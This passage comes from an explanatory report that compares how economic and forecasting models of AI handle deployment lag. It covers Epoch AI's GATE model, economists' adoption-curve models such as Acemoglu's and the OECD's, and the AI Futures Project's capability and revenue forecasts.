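Users can set a_K between 0.5 and 2 years, and the loss in the example is 17% at the low end and 38% at the high end. The evidence for the default is imprecise. A study of the British economy from 1970 to 2000 found values of about one to three years, and other estimates range from 0.1 to 10. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, singled out the capital adjustment cost as an assumption that needed a better explanation.

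Chips have a steeper version of the same cost:

I_Q = Q / (χ × a_Q × H) × ((a_Q × I_q × H / Q + 1)^χ − 1)

Q is the existing chips' computing power, H is the computing power that a dollar buys at normal prices, I_q is the value of the added chips at those prices, and I_Q is what they actually cost. The exponent χ is 4 by default, and the timescale a_Q is two years. With an exponent of 2, the formula would be the same as for ordinary capital. At the default settings, if the planner spends what it would cost to replace all existing chips at normal prices, the added chips are worth only 37% of that amount at those prices.

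The next table applies both formulas to different speeds of expansion and shows the average price of the additions as a multiple of the normal price.

| Added in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Ordinary capital | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 200% | 2 | 39 |

Chips also wear out or become obsolete at a rate of 30% a year. Just replacing them costs more than twice the normal price.

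Erdil and colleagues base the two-year timescale for chips on how long it takes to build a chip factory, which averaged 1.6 to 2.2 years depending on the region. In reality, no amount of money can get a new factory running within a month. GATE instead represents this delay as a higher price, so a planner willing to pay ten times the normal price can double the world's chips within a year, before subtracting those that wear out.

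Raising the adjustment cost would be a poor substitute for a deployment lag. A higher cost makes chips scarcer, whereas slow adoption could leave many of them idle. GATE's planner can also still move existing chips to new tasks immediately if, for example, AI learns to do another 5% of tasks.

### How much the remaining tasks hold back output

GATE's other main brake is the task bottleneck. The formula for combined labour is:

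T = (average of T_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how well more work on one task can make up for less work on another. It is always negative in GATE (−0.65 by default), and the lower it is, the more the scarcest kinds of work limit the total.

If AI supplies unlimited labour for a task, T_i^ρ falls to zero, and only the remaining tasks limit the total. When AI does this for a share f of all tasks, combined labour can rise at most by a factor of:

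(1 − f)^(1/ρ) if people stay with their old tasks, or (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1) if they spread out over the remaining ones

In the paper's example, ρ is −0.5, workers do not move between tasks, and a third of tasks get unlimited labour. Combined labour then rises by a factor of (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. Erdil and colleagues describe this as the increase in total output, but labour has an exponent of 0.65 in the production function, so world output would rise by a factor of about 1.7 if capital stayed the same.

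The table shows the highest possible output in the same kind of calculation, as a multiple of output without AI. It compares the default ρ with ρ = −5, the lowest value in the model's range.

| Tasks with unlimited AI labour | ρ = −0.65, people move | ρ = −0.65, people stay | ρ = −5, people move | ρ = −5, people stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.95 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| Half | 3.1 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
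| 90% | 45 | 10 | 6 | 1.35 |

Even with the severe bottleneck, output can grow sixfold when AI does 90% of tasks, if all the people it replaces can move to the other 10%. Without that movement, output grows by only about a third. Free movement multiplies the possible output by about 4.5 in this row, whatever the value of ρ.

The evidence for the default value is thin. Erdil and colleagues take it from a review of how easily capital and labour replace each other in the American economy, but the model uses it for how easily one task replaces another. In empiricrafting's podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economist Seth Benzell also objects to using one number for every pair of tasks. He says he doesn't know how anyone would estimate it for trimming a hedge and driving a bus. His co-host Andrey Fradkin replies that macroeconomists make such assumptions all the time, but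 agrees that this one matters a great deal here.

Golub raises the related problem that GATE keeps ρ fixed. AI that now makes experienced staff more productive might later supervise or replace them. He thinks many of GATE's qualitative predictions could be fragile if ρ changed over time or differed across the economy.

GATE has only one consumer product, so it leaves out another bottleneck. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *On Not Feeling the AGI* pointed out that when some products become very cheap, people tend to spend a larger share of their money on the others. If AI made shoes almost free but concerts no cheaper, spending would shift towards concerts, and overall growth would depend more and more on the products that AI improved least.

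### Research, doubt and workers who cannot move

GATE has three optional additions that make the simulation less aggressive. They are off by default.

The research wedge reflects that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, since competitors and customers benefit too. A planner who cares about everyone would therefore do more research than the companies would. In Epoch AI's documentation, the wedge divides research spending, which makes research less productive. Erdil and colleagues use a default divisor of 8. Because progress depends only weakly on spending, with an exponent of 0.14, the same budget still produces about three-quarters as much progress per year. In the paper's appendix, the wedge lowers only the planner's expectations, so research turns out better than planned. In both versions, the wedge delays the development of better AI, not its deployment, because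 the planner uses that AI as soon as it exists.

With investor uncertainty switched on, the planner is unsure whether AI will eventually do every task, and it invests less while full automation looks doubtful. In an example from the documentation, the planner gives a 50% chance that AI will never get past 50% of tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 80%, and a 20% chance that it will reach 100%. When AI passes 50%, the planner rules out the first possibility and becomes more optimistic. The paper's formula then raises the other two chances to 60% and 40%, although the documentation gives 55% and 45%.

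This delays capability by lowering investment, and again doesn't affect the use of existing AI. The planner also learns faster than real investors might, because in GATE a new AI system's abilities are known immediately. Investors who judged AI by how many firms used it would also have to wait for firms to deploy it.

The last addition stops workers from ever changing tasks. By default, as in Davidson's model, anyone AI replaces starts a new task immediately. Real workers fall between these extremes, since many can retrain but need months or years to do it.

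Of the three, the restriction on moving people to other work comes closest to a deployment lag, because retraining staff is part of what slows firms down. But AI in the simulation still takes over its tasks at once, and the restriction removes only the benefit of reassigning workers. A lag would fade with time, whereas this restriction tightens the bottleneck until AI can do the remaining tasks itself. Erdil and colleagues call it an extremely conservative assumption and hope to add cases between the two extremes.

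Even with all three additions, GATE produces explosive growth (usually defined as more than 30% a year) around the time AI can do every task.

### Why the default run is so fast

Potlogea and Ho report that GATE's default settings give world growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider "extremely unlikely". In the model, the best level of AI investment in 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24% of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI's Stargate project had announced. Epoch AI had already called a similar result unrealistic when it launched the model, and it warns in the documentation that GATE's outputs are not Epoch's own forecasts.

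The planner invests so heavily because it foresees full automation. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value. For a planner who is certain that this will happen, reaching that point a few years earlier is worth trillions of dollars, even if the first chips earn very little.

Surprisingly, growth in GATE's default run can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth of 30% requires AI that can do between 50% and 70% of tasks.

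The bottleneck formula helps explain this. If AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to 30%, with unlimited AI labour on those tasks and people free to move to the others, output rises by 51% even with no new capital. If this takes two years, growth is about 23% a year. This matches GATE's figure for 2027 only by coincidence, since the simulation also has scarce chips and growing capital. If firms took ten years to put the same AI to use, growth would be only about 4% a year. Much of the explosive growth therefore depends on how quickly firms start using what AI can already do.

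### Should GATE include a deployment lag?

Fradkin and Benzell both put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Fradkin's main reason is that the economy would take time to adjust. Builders cannot quickly replace the housing stock, new treatments may still need clinical trials, and patients may not accept robot surgery right away. He also doubts that automating a task always raises productivity much. Software now produces most of their podcast's transcript, but it saved them little work because they probably wouldn't have made one without it.

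Mowshowitz finds very high growth plausible if AI keeps improving and remains under human control. But he objects that GATE leaves out regulatory, legal and social obstacles, and so doesn't address what to expect without a rapid takeoff. Erdil and colleagues say a later version might include rules that would keep AI out of certain jobs, such as judge or lawyer.

Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE doesn't represent the spread of technology through the economy. They reply that the more bottlenecks they add to moderate its predictions, the more they have to ask whether they are forcing it to give the answer they want. They made the three additions optional for the same reason. Their original aim was to learn what this kind of growth model would predict.

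The reply is a good argument against choosing a seven-year lag because it brings 2027 growth down to 4%, but it is much weaker against a lag estimated from data on how quickly firms have adopted AI or earlier technologies. GATE's capital adjustment cost is similarly based on studies of past investment. Leaving out the lag amounts to setting it to zero years, which is one of the few values that the evidence clearly rules out.

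Potlogea and Ho also take some reassurance from the fact that some critics find GATE too aggressive while others find it too conservative. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is far too conservative. He argues that it effectively ignores what superhuman AI could do, such as building chip factories much faster. He found GATE's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median forecast. If he is right, the adjustment cost for chips should fall as AI improves.

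These objections apply to different periods, so they don't cancel out. A deployment lag matters most for economic growth over the next few years, while AI still depends on ordinary firms to install it. Superhuman AI would matter later, mainly for how fast capability grows. GATE could therefore overestimate economic growth in 2027 and underestimate how fast capability grows shortly before full automation.

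In his review, Golub calls GATE an impressive achievement, praises its detailed treatment of computing and its limits on growth, and recommends publishing the paper. He makes many suggestions, including adding taxes and subsidies to the model so that investment differs from the planner's ideal, but he doesn't suggest a deployment lag. He also dislikes the idea that the economy "accumulates" digital workers. In his view, it accumulates algorithms and chips, and an AI worker is only a program that someone starts and stops as needed.

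Adding an adoption lag to GATE would delay AI development as well as the rise in output. Chips lose 30% of their computing power each year, so those bought today would retain only about a fifth of it after five years. A planner who knew that firms needed five years to adopt AI would therefore put off buying many of the chips needed to run it. Lower output in the meantime would leave less money for training and research, which would delay capability milestones. Potlogea and Ho list expected regulatory barriers to AI adoption among the possible reasons why actual investment is so far below $25 trillion. If investors expect such barriers, the deployment lag is already holding back AI development, even before most firms face it.

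## How do economists' models use adoption curves to set the pace of AI's effects?

Economists who forecast AI's effects on output and jobs usually treat the eventual extent of automation as given. They set the speed of adoption with a separate parameter, which they can estimate from the spread of electricity, computers or phones. In their models, unlike in GATE, AI's effects over the next decade therefore depend heavily on how long firms take to adopt it.

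### The same automation at different speeds

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, a working paper from the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, compares economies that automate the same share of work at different speeds. Automation follows a logistic curve up to a fixed ceiling:

share of tasks automated = ī × a, where a grows by κ × a × (1 − a) per year

Here ī is the share of tasks that AI will eventually take over, a is the fraction of that automation that has already happened, and κ (kappa) is the adoption speed, the same parameter as k in the earlier logistic formula. A higher κ makes automation happen sooner without increasing the total. Each automated task displaces one worker, so displacement peaks when half of the eventual automation has happened, at ī × κ / 4 of the workforce per year.

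Displaced workers become unemployed and retrain for jobs that AI cannot do. In the paper's figures, ī is 35% and retraining succeeds at a rate of 20% a year, so it takes about five years on average. Some people give up and leave the labour force for good, and more do so when newly displaced workers arrive faster than others finish retraining, and when wages fall in the jobs they are retraining for.

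| | Slow adoption, κ = 0.15 | Fast adoption, κ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for adoption to go from 10% to 90% | 29 years | 4.4 years |
| Workers displaced in the worst year | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| Peak unemployment, share of working-age people | about 5% | about 10% |
| People who leave the labour force for good | 6.8% | 14.7% |
| Final wage in the remaining jobs, compared with the start | −20% | −15% |

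Levy Yeyati proves that peak unemployment rises with κ but gives no figures for the peak. The peaks in the table come from solving the paper's equations with its parameters, assuming that 5% of the eventual automation has happened at the start. With this assumption, the equations reproduce the paper's figures for permanent exit. Adoption is nearly seven times faster in the second column, but peak unemployment only doubles, partly because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

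Wages in the remaining jobs fall further at first under fast adoption, because retrained workers arrive sooner. After about 33 years, wages are higher than under slow adoption, because fewer people have completed retraining. From wages alone, fast adoption would then seem to have been better for workers.

The figures for permanent exit deserve some caution. The model measures congestion by dividing the number of newly displaced workers by the number who finish retraining. Almost nobody is retraining at the start, so measured congestion is extreme even though the queue is nearly empty. Two years into the slow scenario, only about 0.2% of working-age people are unemployed, but in the model they give up at a rate of nearly 80% a year. Levy Yeyati also leaves out the effect of higher output on wages and acknowledges that this overstates how many people leave.

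To find the best adoption speed, Levy Yeyati weighs output against unemployment and permanent exit, counting each person who exits five times as heavily as each person who is unemployed. The best speed is κ = 0.36, at which adoption takes about 12 years to go from 10% to 90%. Levy Yeyati compares this with an "illustrative" market speed of 0.90, or about five years, and concludes that firms adopt too fast because they ignore how their layoffs crowd the retraining system.

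That comparison is weak. The paper's calibration table gives a range of 0.3 to 0.6 for κ, based on surveys of AI adoption. The best speed is inside this range and the supposed market speed is well above it, so on the paper's own evidence firms could already be adopting AI at about the right pace. The cost assigned to permanent exit is also meant to match the observed gap between the two speeds, but nobody can observe the best speed. The argument that firms ignore some of the costs they impose on others still holds, but the calibration is little help in estimating how far their pace exceeds the best speed.

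### A ten-year cut-off instead of a curve

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates AI's effect over ten years without an adoption curve. About 20% of tasks in the American economy, weighted by pay, are "exposed", meaning that AI could do them or greatly speed them up. Firms will find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, a figure from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. The share of tasks affected is therefore:

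0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6%

Acemoglu then applies Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) in proportion to that part's size. The resulting gain is no more than 0.66% over the decade, which implies an average cost saving of about 14% on the affected tasks. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, call the 0.66% figure deliberately conservative.

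Acemoglu's calculation counts only tasks that become profitable to automate within ten years. If firms automated every exposed task at the same average saving, the gain would be about 2.9%, more than four times as large. The calculation can't be used to work out how much of that difference would arrive in the following decade and how much would never arrive, because the 23% of exposed tasks it counts reflects both the cost of automation and the time firms need.

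The formula can also give much larger estimates. Aghion and Bunel (2024) applied it in *AI and Growth* with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

### Adoption rates from electricity, computers and phones

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, replaced the cut-off with an adoption rate. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, calculate the gain in each industry from three numbers:

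productivity gain after ten years = gain on tasks done with AI × share of tasks exposed × share of firms using AI

Filippucci, Gal and Schief set the gain on each task at 30%, based on experiments with workers who used AI for jobs such as coding and customer service. In slides on the same work (2025), they put adoption after ten years at 23% in the low scenario, close to the path of electricity in American firms, and 40% in the high scenario, close to that of computers and the internet. In an industry where half of all tasks are exposed to AI, productivity would rise over the decade by 3.5% with low adoption and 6% with high adoption.

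For the whole American economy, the result is 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The high scenario assumes both faster adoption and that developers build more software around the AI, which exposes more tasks. Raising adoption from 23% to 40% multiplies the gain by about 1.7, and the extra exposure accounts for most of the remaining factor of 1.4.

In a later study, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) extend the method to the G7 countries. They fit S-shaped curves for slow adoption (based on electricity), medium adoption (computers and the internet) and fast adoption (mobile phones). Depending on the curve, 30% to about 60% of American firms use AI in their core business by 2034. AI then adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in the United States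 and Britain. It adds 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, where adoption is slower and finance and other industries exposed to AI are smaller.

The medium and fast scenarios assume the same AI capabilities, so the difference between them shows the effect of adoption speed alone. The gain across the G7 rises from 0.5–1.0 points a year in the medium scenario, where AI spreads like computers, to 0.8–1.3 points in the fast one, where it spreads like mobile phones.

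The estimates have also risen. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project that AI will raise annual total factor productivity growth in the United States by up to 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 two years earlier.

### Projections for each year

An adoption rate for a single future year is enough to calculate an average over a decade, but government budgeting requires estimates for each year. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, provides these for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania that estimates the effects of American policies. Arnon starts from Acemoglu's formula and multiplies the long-run gain by the share of adoption reached in each year.

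Arnon bases the adoption path on how personal computers, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones spread at work. Arnon counts the years from each technology's first mass-market product (for generative AI, ChatGPT in 2022) and extracts the pattern the four curves share. Typically, 40 to 50% of workers use such a technology after ten years, and adoption then grows much more slowly. The projection extends this pattern to 35 years.

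AI's contribution to productivity growth follows the slope of the adoption curve, so it rises and then fades. The projected contribution is 0.01 percentage points in 2025, 0.18 points in 2030 and about 0.2 points at the peak in 2032. The American economy is projected to be 1.5% larger by 2035 than it would be without AI, nearly 3% larger by 2055 and 3.7% larger by 2075.

Arnon's ceiling rises over time, but not by much compared with forecasts of transformative impact. Over two decades, the share of the economy that AI affects grows from just under 10% to about 15%, and the average saving in labour costs rises from 25% to 40%. Together, these changes make the long-run gain about two and a half times as large as it would be with today's tools and economy. Arnon sets the schedule for both changes in advance, independently of adoption.

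The curve may make the deployment lag look too short because the historical data measure adoption more broadly than the formula does. In the formula, adoption means the share of profitable tasks that firms have handed to AI. In the data, a worker counts as a computer user after using one at all, and for cloud computing Arnon counts everyone employed at a firm that uses it. The OECD economists try to avoid this problem by counting only firms that use AI in core business functions.

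Oxford Economics, a forecasting company, makes similar assumptions in its model of the world economy. *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact* (Santaniello and Moroz, 2026) describes one setting for the share of tasks that generative AI can automate and another for the share of those tasks that firms actually automate. In the baseline, adoption follows an S-curve that reaches 80% of possible applications by 2040 in most advanced economies. This curve reflects the forecasters' expectations, and subscribers can change it. American productivity is about 3.5% higher after a decade and 4.5% higher in the long run. With faster adoption, world growth in the 2030s averages close to 3% a year instead of 2.4%.

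| Model | Form of the lag | Source of its value | Horizon | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy Yeyati | Logistic curve up to a fixed ceiling | Surveys of AI adoption for the range of κ; chosen speeds in the scenarios | 100 years in the figures | 6.8% of people leave work for good at κ = 0.15, 14.7% at κ = 1.00 |
| Acemoglu | Cut-off after ten years | Study of computer vision | 10 years | Productivity up by at most 0.66% in total |
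| Filippucci and colleagues, United States | Adoption rate after ten years | Electricity; computers and the internet | 10 years | 0.25 to 0.6 points of productivity growth a year |
| Filippucci and colleagues, G7 | S-curves at three speeds | Electricity; computers and the internet; mobile phones | To 2034 | 0.2 to 1.3 points of growth in output per worker a year |
| Arnon | Adoption share for each year | Computers, internet, cloud and smartphones at work | To 2075 | Output up by 1.5% in 2035 and 3.7% in 2075 |
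| Santaniello and Moroz | S-curve reaching 80% by 2040 | Forecasters' expectation | About a decade, then the long run | American productivity up by 3.5%, later 4.5% |

Three of these models use 23%, each with a different meaning. Acemoglu uses it for the share of exposed tasks that firms will automate within ten years. In the OECD's low scenario, it is the share of firms that use AI after ten years. Arnon uses it for the share of exposed tasks that firms will ever automate, and then applies an adoption curve to it. If the number already includes ten years of slow adoption, as it does in Acemoglu's calculation, Arnon partly counts the same delay twice.

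### Slow adoption never delays AI itself

All these models hold AI's abilities fixed or let them improve on a schedule that does not depend on adoption. Slow adoption therefore postpones the benefits without making AI less capable in a given year. In Levy Yeyati's model, for example, slowing adoption by cutting κ from 1.00 to 0.15 does not change the share of tasks eventually automated, which stays at 35%. In Davidson's model or GATE, a similar delay would also postpone better AI, because it would leave less money for chips and research.

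Even in Oxford Economics' pessimistic scenario, where firms earn less from AI than they hoped and cut their investment, lower spending on data centres does not reduce the share of tasks that AI can do, because the model's user sets that share.

Leaving out feedback matters little if the effects are this small, because an economy 1.5% larger in 2035 would spend hardly any more on AI. But the effects are small largely because of the low ceiling built into the models, so we can't conclude from their results that feedback is unimportant. AI companies also depend much more on their own sales than on total output, so slow adoption could leave them less money for the next training run even if national growth hardly changed.

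### What past adoption can and cannot tell a modeller

The main advantage of this design is that economists can base the speed of adoption on past data, which leaves them less freedom to tune a model towards the answer they want. Readers who think AI will spread faster than electricity or computers did can replace the rate and recalculate. The models also make predictions that economists can test with surveys within a few years. According to survey data that Arnon uses, generative AI was spreading at work somewhat faster by late 2024 than the earlier technologies had.

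But the ceiling is very hard to estimate from early adoption data. Suppose AI does 3% of all tasks this year and 6% two years later. The table shows two logistic curves with different ceilings that both fit these numbers exactly.

| Year | Ceiling of 30% of tasks, κ = 0.41 | Ceiling of 90% of tasks, κ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 26% | 51% |

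The curves are less than one percentage point apart after four years, a gap few surveys could detect, but after ten years one economy has automated twice as much work as the other. Modellers therefore can't estimate the ceiling from early adoption data, and usually take it from ratings of which tasks AI can do.

These ratings go out of date quickly. The OECD economists and Arnon both rely on ratings based on the language models of 2023, or on those models with extra software. By 2034, the end of the G7 projections, the ratings will be eleven years old. Levy Yeyati takes the ceiling from international surveys of how much work is routine. That made sense for earlier automation, but Lennox and Dixon (2026) point out in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* that generative AI also does non-routine mental work. Levy Yeyati accepts that the ceiling would in reality change with AI's capabilities,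 prices and regulation.

Disagreements about the ceiling can easily matter more than disagreements about speed. Lennox and Dixon don't model the adoption path and calculate only the Australian economy's end state, which they take to be roughly two decades away. In their main case, firms use AI to assist with 46.7% of the tasks people did before and automate another 9.1%, and output is 29.8% higher. About two-thirds of that gain comes from extra investment and from workers and capital moving to better uses, which simpler formulas mostly leave out. Even the remaining third is several times larger than Arnon's gain for 2055, and no plausible change to the adoption curve would close that gap.

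With a fixed ceiling, the boost to productivity growth also ends once adoption is complete. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare such a technology to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. They contrast it with the dynamo, which led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which made research itself more productive. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, find early signs that generative AI keeps improving and leads to other innovations, which would make the light bulb a poor comparison.

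If the ceiling in Levy Yeyati's model rose evenly from 35% to 70% of tasks over 20 years, another 1.75 percentage points of work would become automatable each year. Firms in the slow scenario automate 1.3 points in their busiest year, so even if they kept up that pace every year, the gap between what AI can do and what firms have automated would widen.

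## How do the AI 2027 authors' forecasts handle the step from laboratory to economy?

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, concentrates on AI's abilities, whereas economists' models mostly take those abilities as given and concentrate on how fast firms adopt AI. The group's quantitative model forecasts how quickly AI will speed up research inside one leading AI company, and it has no equation for the use of that AI elsewhere. The group covers the wider economy in narrative scenarios. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, has superintelligence by December 2027.

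The model didn't generate the AI 2027 story, though the team's takeoff forecast did influence the spacing of the AI milestones. In AXRP's August 2026 interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland explains that moving events to a later year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team made few such changes. The team also published background forecasts on computing power, timelines, AI goals and security, but none on adoption by firms. When a reader asked in 2026 how long advanced AI would take to solve problems such as disease, the team replied that it had put much less effort into those predictions because they mattered less for decisions.

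### Three stages inside one company

*AI Futures Model* (December 2025) describes the AI Futures Project's current model. The model builds on Davidson's, but uses AI's test results instead of comparisons with the brain to estimate how hard AGI is to build.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the coding at a company trying to build AGI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The modellers guess how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to handle, then extrapolate METR's trend to estimate when AI will reach that length. The simulation then adjusts the date for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for the help that AI already gives researchers.

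Besides coding, research requires choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill the modellers call research taste. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which has as much research taste as the best human researcher and makes all the company's human researchers obsolete. Additional coding helps less and less during this stage because the company has limited computing power for experiments.

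In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers until it reaches superintelligence. This takes months in some simulations. In others, progress stalls, and AI reaches superintelligence only after more chips become available. If only research taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case, but the doublings would get shorter in 38% of simulations.

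### Milestones that need no customers

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as the milestone at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The milestone doesn't require the company to lay anyone off, or any other firm to have the AI. The simulation uses a more exact definition, in which AI working alone on 5% of the company's computing power gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI.

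Two later milestones concern hypothetical work outside the company. "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this means it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it had three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. Superintelligence has to pass a similar test at a much higher standard.

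The three months are a short deployment lag built into this milestone, like the year in Davidson's definition of "readily".

The definition is much less demanding about chips. TED-AI only has to be able to do a tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's computing power for AI. If the computing power needed grows in proportion to the number of jobs, AI that just meets this condition could do about a fifth of them with every AI chip in the United States, and doing all of them would take nearly five times as many chips. Firms could therefore be ready to adopt TED-AI and still have to wait years for enough computing power.

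### The missing economy and Lifland's correction

The AI Futures Project doesn't model AI's effects on hardware research, chip production or the wider economy. The modelled AI company's computing power still grows, but along a path the modellers set in advance. This has the same effect on feedback as an infinite deployment lag outside the company, because AI in the model never helps chip factories produce more chips for the next AI.

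Davidson's correction for deployment delays lengthens takeoff, while Lifland's correction for the economy's absence from the model shortens it. The table shows Lifland's probabilities for the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

| Time to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
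| 3 years or more, or never | 57% | 40% |

Most of the change is in the middle row. Hardware takes longer to improve than software, but Lifland thinks a year of automation might make a substantial difference. If so, a company whose software progress fizzled out could still reach superintelligence within three years with more and better chips. He also expects companies with a huge AI workforce to switch to research that needs less computing power, but he doesn't give separate figures for the two effects.

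The part about hardware assumes that chip makers put new AI to use after only a short lag. If they needed five years, using AI in chip making could hardly contribute to a takeoff of three years or less.

Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in 2026, makes the same correction with a rule. In each simulation, he caps the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with each of the four options equally likely. In a quarter of the simulations, he also sets a minimum of six months, in case real research has bottlenecks that the model lacks.

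In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added one delay inside the company to its model. In earlier versions, a better algorithm improved the company's AI immediately. The model now simulates the training run needed to apply the algorithm, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Schneider-Joseph had asked Davidson for a similar change.

### Extrapolating revenue to the whole world economy

Some of the group's forecasts use AI companies' sales as a sign of what AI can do. The simplest version extends the growth in sales until AI accounts for most of the world economy. At the end of 2025, leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually:

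revenue after t years = $20 billion × 4.1^t

Revenue of $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, would be 5,000 times the starting figure of $20 billion. If sales grow 4.1-fold a year, they would reach that level in about 6.0 years (ln 5,000 / ln 4.1), around the end of 2031. Kokotajlo thinks this is a decent proxy for the date of AGI, though he trusts it less than the full model.

Revenue, unlike a test score, depends on customers. If a new ability takes a year to turn into sales, revenue on any date is 4.1 times lower than it would be without the delay. With a two-year delay, it is about 17 times lower.

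But a constant delay leaves the date of the $100 trillion unchanged, because it had already reduced the $20 billion that companies earned in 2025, and sales keep growing at the same rate. With a steady two-year delay, AI good enough to earn $100 trillion would exist by the end of 2029, two years before the revenue arrives, so treating the revenue date as the date of AGI would put AGI two years too late.

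The impact date moves later if the delay grows. That could happen if AI companies sell first to software firms, which adopt quickly, and later need to win over hospitals and governments. The next table starts from the 2025 figures and adds to whatever delay existed then.

| Extra delay by the end of 2031 | Revenue at that date, per year | Date when revenue reaches $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 trillion | End of 2031 |
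| 1 year | $24 trillion | End of 2032 |
| 2 years | $6 trillion | End of 2033 |
| 3 years | $1.5 trillion | End of 2034 |

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the right threshold is also uncertain. At this growth rate, however, lowering it from $100 trillion to $10 trillion brings the date forward by only 20 months.

### Revenue in the August 2026 update

The group's August 2026 update, subtitled "Uplift and Revenue", uses sales more carefully. The AI Futures Project relates the leading developer's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points:

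revenue = current revenue × 10^((index − current index) / 15)

The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first achieves an Automated Coder. The formula converts that revenue into an index score, and the rest of the model estimates when AI will reach that score. This has an advantage over extrapolating revenue over time, because the forecast date changes if data centre growth slows or AI speeds up research.

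The formula has no term for a deployment lag. The forecasters do mention other omissions, such as the computing power the company uses to serve customers and the size of its profit margins, and they try to allow for these when choosing parameter values.

This formula still gives the right date when revenue lags capability by a constant amount of time, as long as the forecaster estimates the company's revenue on the day the Automated Coder is ready. The index is rising by about 15 points a year, so with a one-year lag, a company earns about a tenth of what its newest AI would bring in once customers had fully adopted it. A forecaster who estimates the revenue after adoption will therefore pick a figure ten times as high and get a date one year too late.

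This relationship would not hold if AI progress sped up. If the lag stayed at one year but the index started rising by 30 points a year, sales would reflect AI 30 points behind the newest instead of 15. Revenue would then be a tenth of what the formula gives, so AI companies' sales would look disappointing while their AI was improving fastest.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's update raised related objections. One argued that much of the revenue in 2026 came from trials at large firms and from deals that suppliers helped finance, so sales could keep rising even if AI stopped improving. Another pointed out that competition could hold revenue down while capability rose. The formula would overestimate AI's capability in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

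Revenue is one of three methods in the update, alongside METR's task lengths and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The forecasters give uplift the most weight. Another advantage of uplift is that it measures AI in use, so it already includes any delay before the company's own engineers adopt new tools.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the part of uplift above 1. That part must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AI would reach the milestone in May 2028. Growth speeds up in the full model, and a reader quoting the group's website gives October 2027 as Kokotajlo's median for this method.

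All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which makes him somewhat more confident in them. Their agreement is only weak evidence that the deployment lag doesn't matter for the revenue method, because a forecaster can easily pick a revenue threshold several times too high or too low. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but admit they may have been biased towards their existing views.

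### The latest medians

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026, they had moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project, mainly because AI was improving at long coding tasks faster than they had expected.

The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. Halstead gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quotes Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI as November 2028.

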